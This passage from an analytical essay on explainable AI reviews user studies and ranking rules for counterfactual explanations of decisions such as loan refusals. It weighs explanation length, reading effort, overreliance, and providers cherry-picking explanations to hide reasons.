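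In 2017, Zemla and colleagues found the opposite with real questions, such as why China's population was not shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Participants preferred an answer that simply joined the two.

Lim and Oppenheimer think both results are right because people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one of their four studies, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year. Those who read three details about the year expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex than those who read only one did (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale). The difference is modest, but the other three studies also supported the idea, including one where people rated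 explanations instead of predicting what they would want.

This could explain why a short counterfactual sometimes seems inadequate. Someone who sees a refused loan as a judgment of their whole financial history may expect several reasons and find "your card debt was too high" suspiciously simple. Someone whose card was declined in a shop probably expects only one reason. Designers could ask loan applicants how many factors they think the bank considered, and check whether those who give high numbers prefer longer counterfactuals.

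*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people prefer to name several jointly sufficient causes, even when the question is about a contrast and one factor accounts for the difference. This weakens the objection that a single difference might be enough for a counterfactual because it answers a narrower question than the one about China. A counterfactual explains why the bank refused the loan *instead of* approving it.

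A stronger objection is that a longer counterfactual usually doesn't just add reasons to a shorter one. Zemla and colleagues' combined answer contained everything in the two shorter answers, so a reader lost nothing by getting it. But C doesn't contain B, because it reduces card debt by $600 instead of $2,500 and makes up for this with changes to other features. If people prefer B to C, it could be because B gives a weightier reason, even if they generally like explanations with more causes.

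More words can also make an explanation seem better. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained a blue car's purpose, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations for detail, completeness and satisfaction. Longer explanations got higher ratings, but length helped less for counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were the longest on average, at about 25 words, and people found them less satisfying than other explanations of the same length.

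It isn't clear that length itself raised the ratings. The people who wrote more had probably also thought more about the scene. One of the worst-rated explanations was "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing", which is short but also vague, and padding it would hardly have helped. Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned more causes, so longer explanations may have been rated higher partly because they included more causes.

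The instructions may partly explain the low ratings for counterfactuals. The researchers asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and added that the new actions didn't have to be good ones. Some people answered, for example, that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. That is a possible alternative, but it doesn't explain why the car stopped. A counterfactual in a loan letter at least names a change that would have led to the result the applicant wanted.

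### Readers in a hurry

People in these studies had time to read, but *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) included some situations with time pressure. It compared explanations for a smart home or office. Seventeen people saw six situations in which a device did something unexpected. For each one, they ranked a causal explanation ("the meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m."), a counterfactual, and no explanation.

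Overall, people preferred neither causal nor counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation told them how. They rated the language of the causal explanations much clearer (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94 for counterfactuals) but rated the content of the two kinds about equally (3.53 against 3.65).

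Both kinds of explanation averaged about 15 words over the six scenes, so we can't conclude that hurried readers want shorter ones. The counterfactuals were probably harder to read because of their grammar. One said that the door would open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", and another said that the blinds would have closed fully "if the plant lights were not off". Writing "after 8:30" and "if the plant lights were on" would have removed the double negatives without changing the advice.

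The result is only suggestive because the study had just 17 participants, all of whom the researchers knew or reached through personal contacts. The scenes in which people favored causal explanations seem to have come first, so people may simply have grown used to counterfactuals later. Since the system discards any counterfactual with more than three changes, the study can't show how a hurried person would react to one with six.

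### When a longer counterfactual wins

Adding a second change to a counterfactual is most likely to help when the reader wants to know why the system decided as it did and a single change seems too trivial to have mattered. The participant in the car-loan study whose plan only added telework might have believed an explanation that also changed income. Changing LinkedIn use instead of income would have made the explanation just as long but no more believable.

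For a reader who wants a plan, a longer counterfactual is better if it replaces an unacceptable change with several acceptable ones. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance of accepting A's raise, an 80 percent chance of accepting each of B's two changes, and a 95 percent chance of accepting each of C's six. If these judgments are independent, the chance of accepting the whole plan is 20 percent for A, 64 percent for B and 74 percent for C, so C is the best choice despite its length. But if the chance of accepting each of C's changes is only 90 percent, the chance of accepting all six falls to 53 percent, and B is better. A long plan therefore has to consist of changes that almost nobody would mind making. These figures also leave out the nuisance of doing six things instead of two, which would count further against C.

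The shortest counterfactual is especially useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. If candidate D changed income and card debt as well as age, the applicant could no longer tell how much of the difference was due to age, and would have a weaker case to present to the bank. The added changes would make the explanation less useful even if they took no effort to read.

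## Can a short explanation earn trust it does not deserve?

A bank could make its letters popular by always showing applicants the counterfactual they like best, but this would be good for them only if they liked the counterfactuals that served them well. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do, so both too much and too little trust are failures.

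Suppose 80 of every 100 letters give advice that will work and 20 give advice that won't, perhaps because the bank changes its model before the applicant reapplies. With one letter design, 90 percent of applicants follow the advice whether or not it is good. With another, 80 percent follow good advice and 30 percent follow bad advice. The first design gets 20 more people to follow the advice (90 against 70), of whom 8 get a loan and 12 waste their effort. It is the better design only if missing a loan is more than one and a half times as bad as wasting the effort.

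Applicants who trust an accurate letter can also draw conclusions it doesn't support. This seems a particular risk with short counterfactuals, because they leave so much out.

### Feeling informed and being informed

In their study of the drink-driving app, Warren and colleagues measured how people felt about explanations as well as what they learned. Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, and after each one they saw the right answer and an explanation. They then predicted its decision in 40 more cases without help. At the end they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

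| What people saw | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal statement | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People trusted the app much more when it gave counterfactuals than when it gave causal statements ($p < 0.001$), although the two helped about equally with predictions. A designer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that counterfactuals had taught people far more. Warren and colleagues worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it.

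The comparison with the third group is more reassuring. Counterfactuals improved predictions by about two cases in 40 and did not significantly raise trust ($p = 0.101$). The increase in trust that Röber and colleagues report for this experiment holds only in comparison with causal statements. The odd result is how little people liked the causal statements. Warren and colleagues suggest that "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" gave people no information that wasn't already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual added a new value.

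The experiment also didn't test short explanations. Every counterfactual changed one feature, and the counterfactuals were the longest of the three texts, at about 17 words.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept a system's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavor. A quarter of the time, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and gave a wrong suggestion.

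In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. The other designs used cognitive forcing, which meant people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The explanation was the same. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace and how they rated the system from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
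|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Complexity | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. They didn't improve results overall, apparently because people also used good advice less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with the forcing designs.

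Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. The averages support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant. The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably from one another, so we can't say the most effective of them was the least popular.

The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked the system less did better when it was wrong. But trusting people tend to follow an AI's mistakes with any design, so these correlations could appear even if the designs had no effect on trust. The evidence is better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In that half of the sample, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing ($p = 0.02$), while in the other half it stayed at 3.93.

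Forcing also doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Still, a bank that asks customers which of two designs they trust more could well choose the one that lets more mistakes through.

### What readers infer from what is missing

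In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases from seven measurements. In one example, a high-risk patient learned that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30 would have meant low risk. Participants then answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to the claim that glucose and body mass index were the most influential of the seven factors in the patient's result.

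The right answer is "cannot infer", because a counterfactual lists changes that would have been enough to change the outcome and doesn't rank the features. Only 39 percent of people chose it, compared with the third expected from guessing. Most people therefore thought they could infer an answer from the counterfactual when they couldn't.

People also saw three other explanations, each with one question about something it stated and one about something it left out. The approximate figures in the table are calculated back from the study's regression coefficients.

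| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Chart of results for different values of two features | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The complete model | 50% | About 27% |

People rated the two charts easiest to understand, and their answers showed that they understood them best, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts than from the counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. Their results fit this, but the questions varied between explanations, which may account for some of the difference.

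The 53 percent for counterfactuals may also be too low. One statement was that a glucose level of 160 and a body mass index of 35 would not have changed the result, and the researchers counted "true" as correct. That answer follows only if the counterfactual gives the smallest change that works. Someone who didn't assume this could reasonably have answered "cannot infer".

Xuan and colleagues connect these mistakes to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. Someone may feel sure they know how a zipper works until they try to draw one. Similarly, an applicant who knows one change that would have brought approval may feel they know how the bank decides. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that a counterfactual often applies to a single case, but people generalize from it. The applicant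 might conclude that the bank doesn't lend to anyone with more than $1,500 of card debt.

In 2026, two researchers proposed a laboratory experiment to test whether counterfactuals produce a stronger illusion of understanding than explanations that show how much each feature contributed. They plan to measure the illusion as the gap between how well people think they understand the system and how well they do. They expect counterfactuals to produce the stronger illusion because they are simple and intuitive, and they expect experts to be less affected. The proposal contains no results, so these predictions are untested.

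The results of Xuan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a short explanation can earn undeserved trust. People were more likely to notice what was missing from a counterfactual than from a chart of feature importance. With the chart, people who wrongly answered the question about missing information were significantly more confident than those who answered correctly, but with counterfactuals the difference was not significant. The chart described the model as a whole, while the proposed experiment concerns explanations of individual decisions, so its result could be different.

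### What candidate B leaves out

Candidate A shows that a higher income alone would have been enough for approval. But an applicant who sees only candidate B (less card debt and a smaller loan) might conclude that debt and loan size were the bank's main concerns and that their income of $38,000 was fine.

This mistake could get them rejected for the loan a second time. Suppose the bank's model adds up points and the application fell 23 points short. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 1 point, each $1,000 less card debt adds 6, and each $1,000 less borrowed adds 3.2. Candidate A raises income by $23,000, which adds 23 points. Candidate B cuts the card debt and the loan by $2,500 each, which adds 15 points for the debt and 8 for the loan, also 23 in total.

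Suppose the applicant decides that income isn't the problem, takes a less stressful job at $34,000, and does everything in B. The lower income takes 4 points off their score, and the bank refuses them again. B was true for someone earning $38,000, but the applicant couldn't tell from the letter that it depended on income.

Candidate C would probably have prevented this mistake because it includes a small rise in income, but like B, it does not indicate that age mattered.

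### Whoever chooses the explanation chooses what it hides

All four candidates are true, so the bank can show any of them without lying. It usually has more choice. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared counterfactuals from ten algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only their bank account, and a third changed all 14 features. A preference for short explanations would rule out the third but wouldn't help the bank choose between the first two, which give the applicant quite different reasons.

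Goethals and colleagues think this freedom can be useful when both sides want the same thing, for example when a company's engineers look for errors in a model. It is more worrying when their interests conflict. A bank could rerun an algorithm until it produced a convenient explanation, and the applicant might never learn that they had grounds to contest the decision.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender named Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that being a man would also have been enough. Here the *longer* explanation hides the discrimination, and a strict rule of showing the explanation with the fewest changes would have exposed it.

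They define cherry-picking by comparing an explanation with the provider's own ranking rule. The rule gives each available counterfactual $e$ for an applicant $x$ a score $u(x, e)$, and a fixed procedure breaks any ties. A provider has cherry-picked if it shows a counterfactual for which

$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1,$$

that is, one that doesn't come first under the rule. Bob claimed to prefer fewer changes, so he cherry-picked.

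But a provider can choose the rule after seeing the candidates and so avoid being caught. If our bank ranks candidates by the number of changes, A and D tie for first place, and the applicant may learn that age mattered. If the bank would rather not mention age, it can claim to prefer the candidate whose largest percentage change is smallest, a rule that sounds just as sensible. C then comes first, because none of its changes exceeds 20 percent, while D raises the applicant's age by 52 percent.

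Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided counterfactuals involving sex, marital status or family relationship. They used a standard income dataset and gave the auditor the provider's code. Ten cases were enough to show that something was wrong when the provider claimed to minimize the size of change. The same ten cases showed no problem when it claimed to minimize the *number* of changes, and only 8 of the first 100 cases did.

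Many counterfactuals tie on the number of changes, so a designer can more easily choose one for other reasons and justify it by its length. Designers who favor short explanations therefore need to be especially careful about how they break ties.

An explanation can also hide a reason without anyone intending to deceive. Designers often exclude changes to features such as race or gender, as CARE does, because nobody can act on them. An honest bank that leaves out D because the applicant can't become 41 hides the same fact as a bank covering up age discrimination.

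### The unread full explanation

Defenders of short explanations can reply, with some truth, that a full explanation informs nobody if nobody reads it. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, the complete model contained everything needed to work out a prediction, but only half of participants answered correctly when asked what it stated. Participants were also less likely to notice the limits of what they could infer from the complete model than from a counterfactual. If checking takes too much effort, people may accept what they are told, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

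A full explanation may even reassure people who don't read it properly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations by the language model GPT-4 made people defer to its recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong. It also reports that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust. It credits this finding to Buçinca and colleagues, but they were describing earlier research by Bansal and colleagues. Long explanations can therefore earn undeserved trust too, so the bank wouldn't solve the problem by sending every applicant the whole model.

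But the reply doesn't justify sending B alone. The bank could add eight words, "This assumes that your income does not fall", to address the most harmful mistake in the example. It could also offer more detail on request. We don't know how well such a warning would work, and Xuan and colleagues doubt that stating an explanation's limits is enough, partly because there are too many to list. A bank would have to decide which wrong conclusions are likely to do the most harm and test whether the warning prevents them.

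People also sometimes do better with the whole answer than with part of it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions. This suggests that people will use a fuller explanation when it helps them check something.

Besides the applicant, a debt adviser, a lawyer or a regulator might read all four candidates and notice that age alone could have changed the decision. Full records wouldn't expose every abuse, since even an auditor with the provider's code can miss cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues therefore rely more on standard procedures that others can reproduce than on catching bad choices afterward. Under such a procedure, the bank would decide how to choose between A and D before seeing either.

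## How can candidates be ranked when reading effort counts?

A bank needs a ranking rule to decide in advance which counterfactual to show. Researchers have proposed several, and most favor short counterfactuals. Apart from the simplest rule, which counts changes, they have tested only one on people, and that one ignores length. Support for the others comes from proofs and computer experiments with existing data.

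### Fewest changes

The simplest rule is to show the candidate that changes the fewest features. In the loan example, A and D tie with one change each, ahead of B with two and C with six. A bank that offers counterfactuals as plans should remove D because it is infeasible, which leaves A first.

The result depends on when the bank checks feasibility. If the bank removes infeasible candidates before ranking, an applicant who can't get a 60 percent raise will see B. If it picks the shortest candidates first and checks them afterward, it discards both D and A, and the same applicant gets no explanation.

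The rule is easy to apply and easy for an outsider to check, because it requires no opinion about how hard each change is. But for the same reason, it treats a raise of $23,000 and a raise of $230 as equally good. It is still some guide to what people want, since participants in the pilot study of loan plans usually chose the shorter plan.

### Breaking ties by generality

Ranking counterfactuals only by their number of changes often produces ties. Lim and colleagues found that in each of 12 datasets the average case had at least two counterfactuals tied for the fewest changes, and in a chess dataset it had about six. They wanted to show the reader only one, to keep mental effort low, and they cite Zhou and colleagues' digit-memory experiment as evidence that effort can reduce trust.

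Their tie-break favors the most general counterfactual. Each explanation compares a person $a$ with a real person $b$ who received a different outcome. Write $H(a,b)$ for the number of features in which they differ and $\hat{b}$ for the outcome that $b$ received. The "counterfactual power" of $b$ is

$$\mathrm{cf}(b,a) = \left|\{x : \hat{x} \neq \hat{b} \ \text{ and } \ H(x,b) \le H(a,b)\}\right|.$$

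The power of $b$ is the number of people with a different outcome from $b$ who are at least as close to $b$ as $a$ is. Each of them could receive $b$ as an explanation no longer than the one $a$ gets. Among tied counterfactuals, the one with the greatest power ranks first.

In the example with eight invented defendants, the young man with a "medium" risk score has two shortest counterfactuals. One compares him with a young woman of another race, and the other with an older woman of his own race. Both women have a "low" score. The first woman could serve as the comparison for him and two other defendants with "medium" scores, so her power is 3. The second could serve for him and only one other, so hers is 2. The young man therefore learns that his score would have been "low" if his sex and race had been different, rather than his sex and age. Lim and colleagues say that a designer could adapt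 the rule to protected features, but they didn't exclude such features in their experiments.

To see how often the tie-break works, they drew 1,000 cases from each dataset, counted how many had a single winner, and repeated this 100 times. Usually more than 80 percent did. On average, the runner-up had at most four fifths of the winner's power, so the winner was also fairly clear. But a gap of that size can come from very few people. In the example with the defendants, one person accounts for a gap of a third.

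Lim and colleagues also found that the winner usually scored better on three further measures than a counterfactual chosen at random from those that tied. This result is less impressive because two of the measures divide counterfactual power, or part of it, by the number of nearby cases, which favored the winner from the start.

The tie-break has the advantage of never making an explanation longer, but it isn't clear why an applicant should care how many other people could receive the same one. Suppose the 41-year-old customer behind D differs in a single feature from 40 refused applicants, and the customer behind A, who earns $61,000, differs in a single feature from 25. D would then rank above A, even though only A is a change an applicant could conceivably make. Generality would be more useful to an engineer who has to describe the model's behavior with a handful of examples. The method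 also works only with categories, so the bank would first have to sort incomes and debts into bands.

### What a theorem can settle

A more abstract approach is to list the properties that any method for producing counterfactuals should have and work out which methods have them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) does this with nine properties, or axioms, three of which are especially relevant to ranking. "Success" means that the method always returns at least one counterfactual. "Novelty" means that a counterfactual lists only values the person doesn't already have. "Weak validity" means that the listed changes alter the decision if everything else stays the same.

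Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is equivalent to choosing the top of what they call a faithful ranking. Such a ranking orders every possible list of feature values and places each list that meets the second and third conditions above every list that doesn't. So any method that always gives a valid answer behaves as if it used a ranking rule.

However, the theorem doesn't help a bank choose between rules. Amgoud and Cooper show that ranking by fewest changes and ranking by smallest distance are both faithful. A rule that put the longest valid counterfactual first would also be faithful, because the definition doesn't restrict the order among valid ones.

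They also describe a less strict preference for short counterfactuals, which rejects a candidate only if it changes every feature that another candidate changes, plus at least one more. In the loan example, this eliminates C, which changes income, as A does, and five other features. A and B both survive because neither changes all the features that the other does. With D removed, the bank would still have to choose between A and B.

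They also prove that no method can satisfy success, novelty and a stronger kind of validity, under which the listed values must lead to a different decision *whatever* the other features are. For some models and applicants, no such counterfactual exists. A better ranking rule therefore can't remove the risk that an applicant follows B but takes a lower-paid job and is refused again, although a warning might reduce it.

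Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people may be better served by an explanation that names the facts that have to change without giving new values. Such an explanation is shorter because it covers every alternative value at once, but it exists only if every alternative would change the decision. In our example, "The bank would have decided differently if your income had not been $38,000" is false, because an income of $37,000 would also have led to a refusal. Amgoud and Cooper did not test their suggestion on readers.

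### A price for each change

A bank that cares about both the size and the number of changes can add them together. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for online shopping. Its system looks for the smallest reduction in a product's ratings that would remove the product from a customer's recommendations. In one example, a phone is recommended to a customer who cares most about battery life. The phone would lose its recommendation if its battery rating fell from 3 to 2.1, so the battery is the explanation. The screen adds more points to the phone's score, but it isn't the explanation because the phone already has the worst screen of the products on offer.

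Write $\Delta$ for the list of changes. Tan and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as

$$C(\Delta) = \|\Delta\|_2 + \gamma\,\|\Delta\|_0,$$

where the first term measures the size of the changes and the second counts them. The weight $\gamma$ (gamma) is the price of one more change. With a high price, the system will accept a large change to one feature to avoid small changes to several.

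In their program, Tan and colleagues replace the count of changes in this formula with the sum of the absolute changes, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next and is hard to minimize with standard methods. The sum tends to keep the number of changes low, but $\gamma$ is then no longer the penalty for each change. They set $\gamma$ to 1 because the two terms had roughly the same scale, which is sensible for computation but isn't based on data about readers.

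Tan and colleagues also evaluated their explanations without readers. They compared the explanations with the features that customers had praised in past reviews, and found that simpler explanations matched the reviews better. This is weak evidence that shorter explanations are better for readers, because reviewers may not mention everything that mattered to them.

### Ranking A, B and C

The same kind of sum can rank the loan candidates. Suppose the bank has removed D and rates the effort of carrying out the others as 8 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. These figures are invented, but the order is plausible: a 60 percent raise is hard to get, while C asks only for small adjustments. Each candidate's score is its effort plus $\gamma$ times its number of changes, and the lowest score wins:

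$$S_A = 8 + \gamma, \qquad S_B = 3 + 2\gamma, \qquad S_C = 2 + 6\gamma.$$

C ranks above B when $2 + 6\gamma < 3 + 2\gamma$, or $\gamma < 0.25$. B ranks above A when $3 + 2\gamma < 8 + \gamma$, or $\gamma < 5$. So C comes first if $\gamma$ is below 0.25, B if it is between 0.25 and 5, and A if it is above 5.

| $\gamma$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | C, B, A |
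| 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 20 | B, A, C |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | 38 | A, B, C |

Ranking only by the number of changes puts A first, as does any $\gamma$ above 5. With $\gamma$ that high, one extra change counts for more than all the effort of carrying out B, which is 3. A bank that ranks only by the number of changes is in effect making this judgment, probably without noticing.

B's lead looks comfortable, since it covers a wide range of $\gamma$, but it depends on the invented efforts. In general, the longer of two candidates wins when

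$$\gamma < \frac{\text{effort of the shorter} - \text{effort of the longer}}{\text{changes in the longer} - \text{changes in the shorter}}.$$

If the applicant already had a better-paid job offer and A's effort were only 4, B would beat A only for $\gamma$ below 1.

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, solve for a similar threshold, but their $\gamma$ has a different meaning. They want to tell people the best order in which to make changes. In their invented credit data, each added point of job skill raises income by 6, so someone who needs 6 more points of income can either raise it directly or gain one point of skill and let income follow. Their $\gamma$ multiplies the work that remains at each step after the earlier steps have had their effect. The plan with two changes wins when

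$$\gamma > \frac{c}{6s_{\text{income}} - s_{\text{skill}}},$$

where $c$ is the basic cost of changing skill, the two $s$ values put skill and income on a common scale, and the denominator is positive. Here a *higher* $\gamma$ favors the plan with more changes.

The example also shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of work. The second plan lists two changes, but the applicant only has to make one of them. C requires slightly more income and savings, and the extra income could provide the extra savings. The reader still has to take in all six of C's changes, so the count is a better measure of reading effort than of work.

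### Choosing a compromise

Weights are hard to choose partly because the measures mean little to most people. Few applicants could say how much distance from the original case they would accept in return for a more plausible counterfactual. In *A Multi-Criteria Approach for Selecting an Explanation from the Set of Counterfactuals*, Stepka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) therefore propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to choose weights.

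Their method first collects candidates from nine existing algorithms. It then discards any that fail to change the decision or that alter a fixed feature, such as race. Next it removes every "dominated" candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. Finally, the method constructs a hypothetical ideal candidate with the best value found on each measure, and picks the real candidate closest to it.

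In the worked example, the algorithms produced 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old in an income dataset. Five were removed because they didn't change the prediction, and another 18 because they changed the person's race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, only 13 were on the Pareto front. The top-ranked counterfactual changed a single feature, raising capital gains from $0 to $17,327. This explanation is short, but few people could act on it. The filter for fixed features doesn't remove changes that are possible in principle but out of reach in practice.

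The winner was also short partly by luck, because the three measures didn't include the number of changes. Stepka and colleagues used the size of the change, the distance to the nearest real cases, and the share of those cases that received the new outcome. With one version of their method, the chosen counterfactuals changed an average of 2.4 features in the dataset where they were shortest and 7.3 in the dataset where they were longest, which is more than in C.

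A bank could simply use effort and number of changes as its measures instead. None of our three candidates then dominates another, because A has the fewest changes, C takes the least effort, and B is better than A on effort and better than C on length. So all three are on the Pareto front, and the choice depends entirely on the last step. The ideal candidate would have C's effort of 2 and A's single change. If the bank rescales each measure so that the best of the three candidates gets 0 and the worst gets 1, the distances are:

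| Candidate | Effort, rescaled | Number of changes, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B is the clear winner, but this method still uses a weight. The sum in the last column is $(\text{effort} - 2)/6 + (\text{changes} - 1)/5$, which ranks the candidates exactly as the earlier formula does with $\gamma = 6/5 = 1.2$. Stepka and colleagues point out that this version of their method is equivalent to adding the rescaled measures with equal weights. The rescaling therefore determines how much each change counts relative to effort. If the bank found a fourth candidate with an effort of 1 and 20 changes, the implied $\gamma$ would fall from 1.2 to about 0.37, even though people's views on how bad a long explanation is would be the same.

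To check whether their compromises were useful, Stepka and colleagues simulated users with 136 combinations of weights for the three measures. In the income dataset, their method's choice was best for about 85 percent of the combinations. This is reassuring if real people's weights are spread evenly over them, but they might well cluster in the other 15 percent. The researchers left the question of whether people make such compromises at all to future work.

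### Weights learned from one person

The rule that researchers tested on people comes from *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In its pilot study, people chose the plan that was easier by the researchers' estimates only about 36 percent of the time, so the researchers decided to estimate separately for each person how hard each change would be.

They recruited 43 people, mainly through a US university and personal contacts, and 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two plans for each. The applications had five features: income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount. From these choices, a statistical model estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. The weighted size of a plan is then

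$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\mathrm{Range}_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the person's own weight for feature $i$ and $\mathrm{Range}_i$ is the spread of that feature's possible values.

The second interview included 15 choices between a plan with a smaller unweighted change and a plan that was easier by the participant's own weights. Participants chose the easier plan 80.2 percent of the time. Most participants shared this preference, with 31 of the 41 choosing the easier plan in at least 70 percent of their choices. Only two people chose the plan with the smaller unweighted change more than half the time.

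The interviewers also looked for the limits of people's preferences. If someone preferred raising their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until the person switched plans or rejected both. Participants had fairly definite limits and could usually give practical reasons for them.

The researchers combined the two findings in a rule called AWP (Acceptability and Weighted Proximity). It first removes every plan that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining plan with the smallest weighted size. They report that it predicts people's choices with 84 percent accuracy, based on 27 correct predictions out of only 32. In the other 337 of the 369 scenarios used to find participants' limits, at most one plan was acceptable, so the weights could not affect the prediction. Even if we treat the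 32 choices as independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68 to 93 percent. The researchers also used the same interviews to design the rule, and they acknowledge that it may fit new people less well.

The 80.2 percent figure is stronger evidence that asking applicants what they find feasible is worthwhile, because the weights and the choices came from separate interviews.

AWP has no term for the number of changes, so a sixth change adds its weighted size but nothing for the effort of reading it. If the efforts in the loan example were one applicant's weighted sizes, and the applicant ruled out raises above 20 percent, AWP would remove A and then rank C ahead of B. The study can't show whether the applicant would agree with that ranking, because it used five features and nobody saw a plan as long as C.

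It did include one test of mental effort. In ten scenarios, participants chose between a plan with an exact figure, such as an income of $5,257.29, and the same plan with a rounded figure, such as $5,500. The researchers expected people to prefer round numbers because they are easier to take in, but participants chose them about half the time (50.6 percent). One explained that they "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". People in a paid one-on-one interview probably read more carefully than most, but the result suggests that small differences in reading effort don't affect which plan people choose.

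### Why nobody knows the right weight

A bank might try to calculate the formula's $\gamma$ from reading times. The highest estimate from the rule-list experiments is that an extra change takes 8.4 seconds to read. Suppose one unit of action effort stands for ten hours of the applicant's time, so that B takes 30 hours and C takes 20. Then $\gamma$ is 8.4 seconds divided by 36,000 seconds, or about 0.0002, and C ranks first by a wide margin. Even if one unit stood for one minute, $\gamma$ would be 0.14, which is still low enough for C to rank first.

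So reading time alone can hardly justify a preference for short plans. Length could matter more if long letters did harm beyond the time they take to read, for example by making applicants give up. Suppose each extra change made another 2 percent of applicants throw the letter away, and losing the chance of a loan were as bad as 50 units of effort. Then each change would add the equivalent of $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ unit of effort on average, and B would come first. But nobody has measured how many applicants give up with each added change, or how much trust they lose.

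The weight $\gamma$ would also depend on what the reader wants, so a single value would be wrong for many readers. People who want to know the reasons for a decision sometimes prefer more features, which would make $\gamma$ negative up to some length. A loan officer doesn't have to carry out the plan, so reading might be the only effort that counts for them.

Researchers could at least narrow down $\gamma$ for people choosing a plan. Given the efforts above, an applicant who prefers B to C has a $\gamma$ above 0.25, and one who prefers B to A has a $\gamma$ below 5. Enough choices between plans that vary independently in effort and length would narrow the range. The interviews behind AWP could have done this if the statistical model had included the number of changes. A $\gamma$ estimated this way would combine people's dislike of doing six things with their dislike of reading about them,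 but the combined figure may be more useful to a bank choosing which plan to show.

### A cap instead of a weight

Until someone does that work, a cap on the number of changes may be easier to defend. The bank removes candidates that the applicant can't carry out or that exceed the cap, then shows the one that takes the least effort. With a cap of three, the bank removes C and shows B, which takes less effort than A. Any cap from two to five gives the same result.

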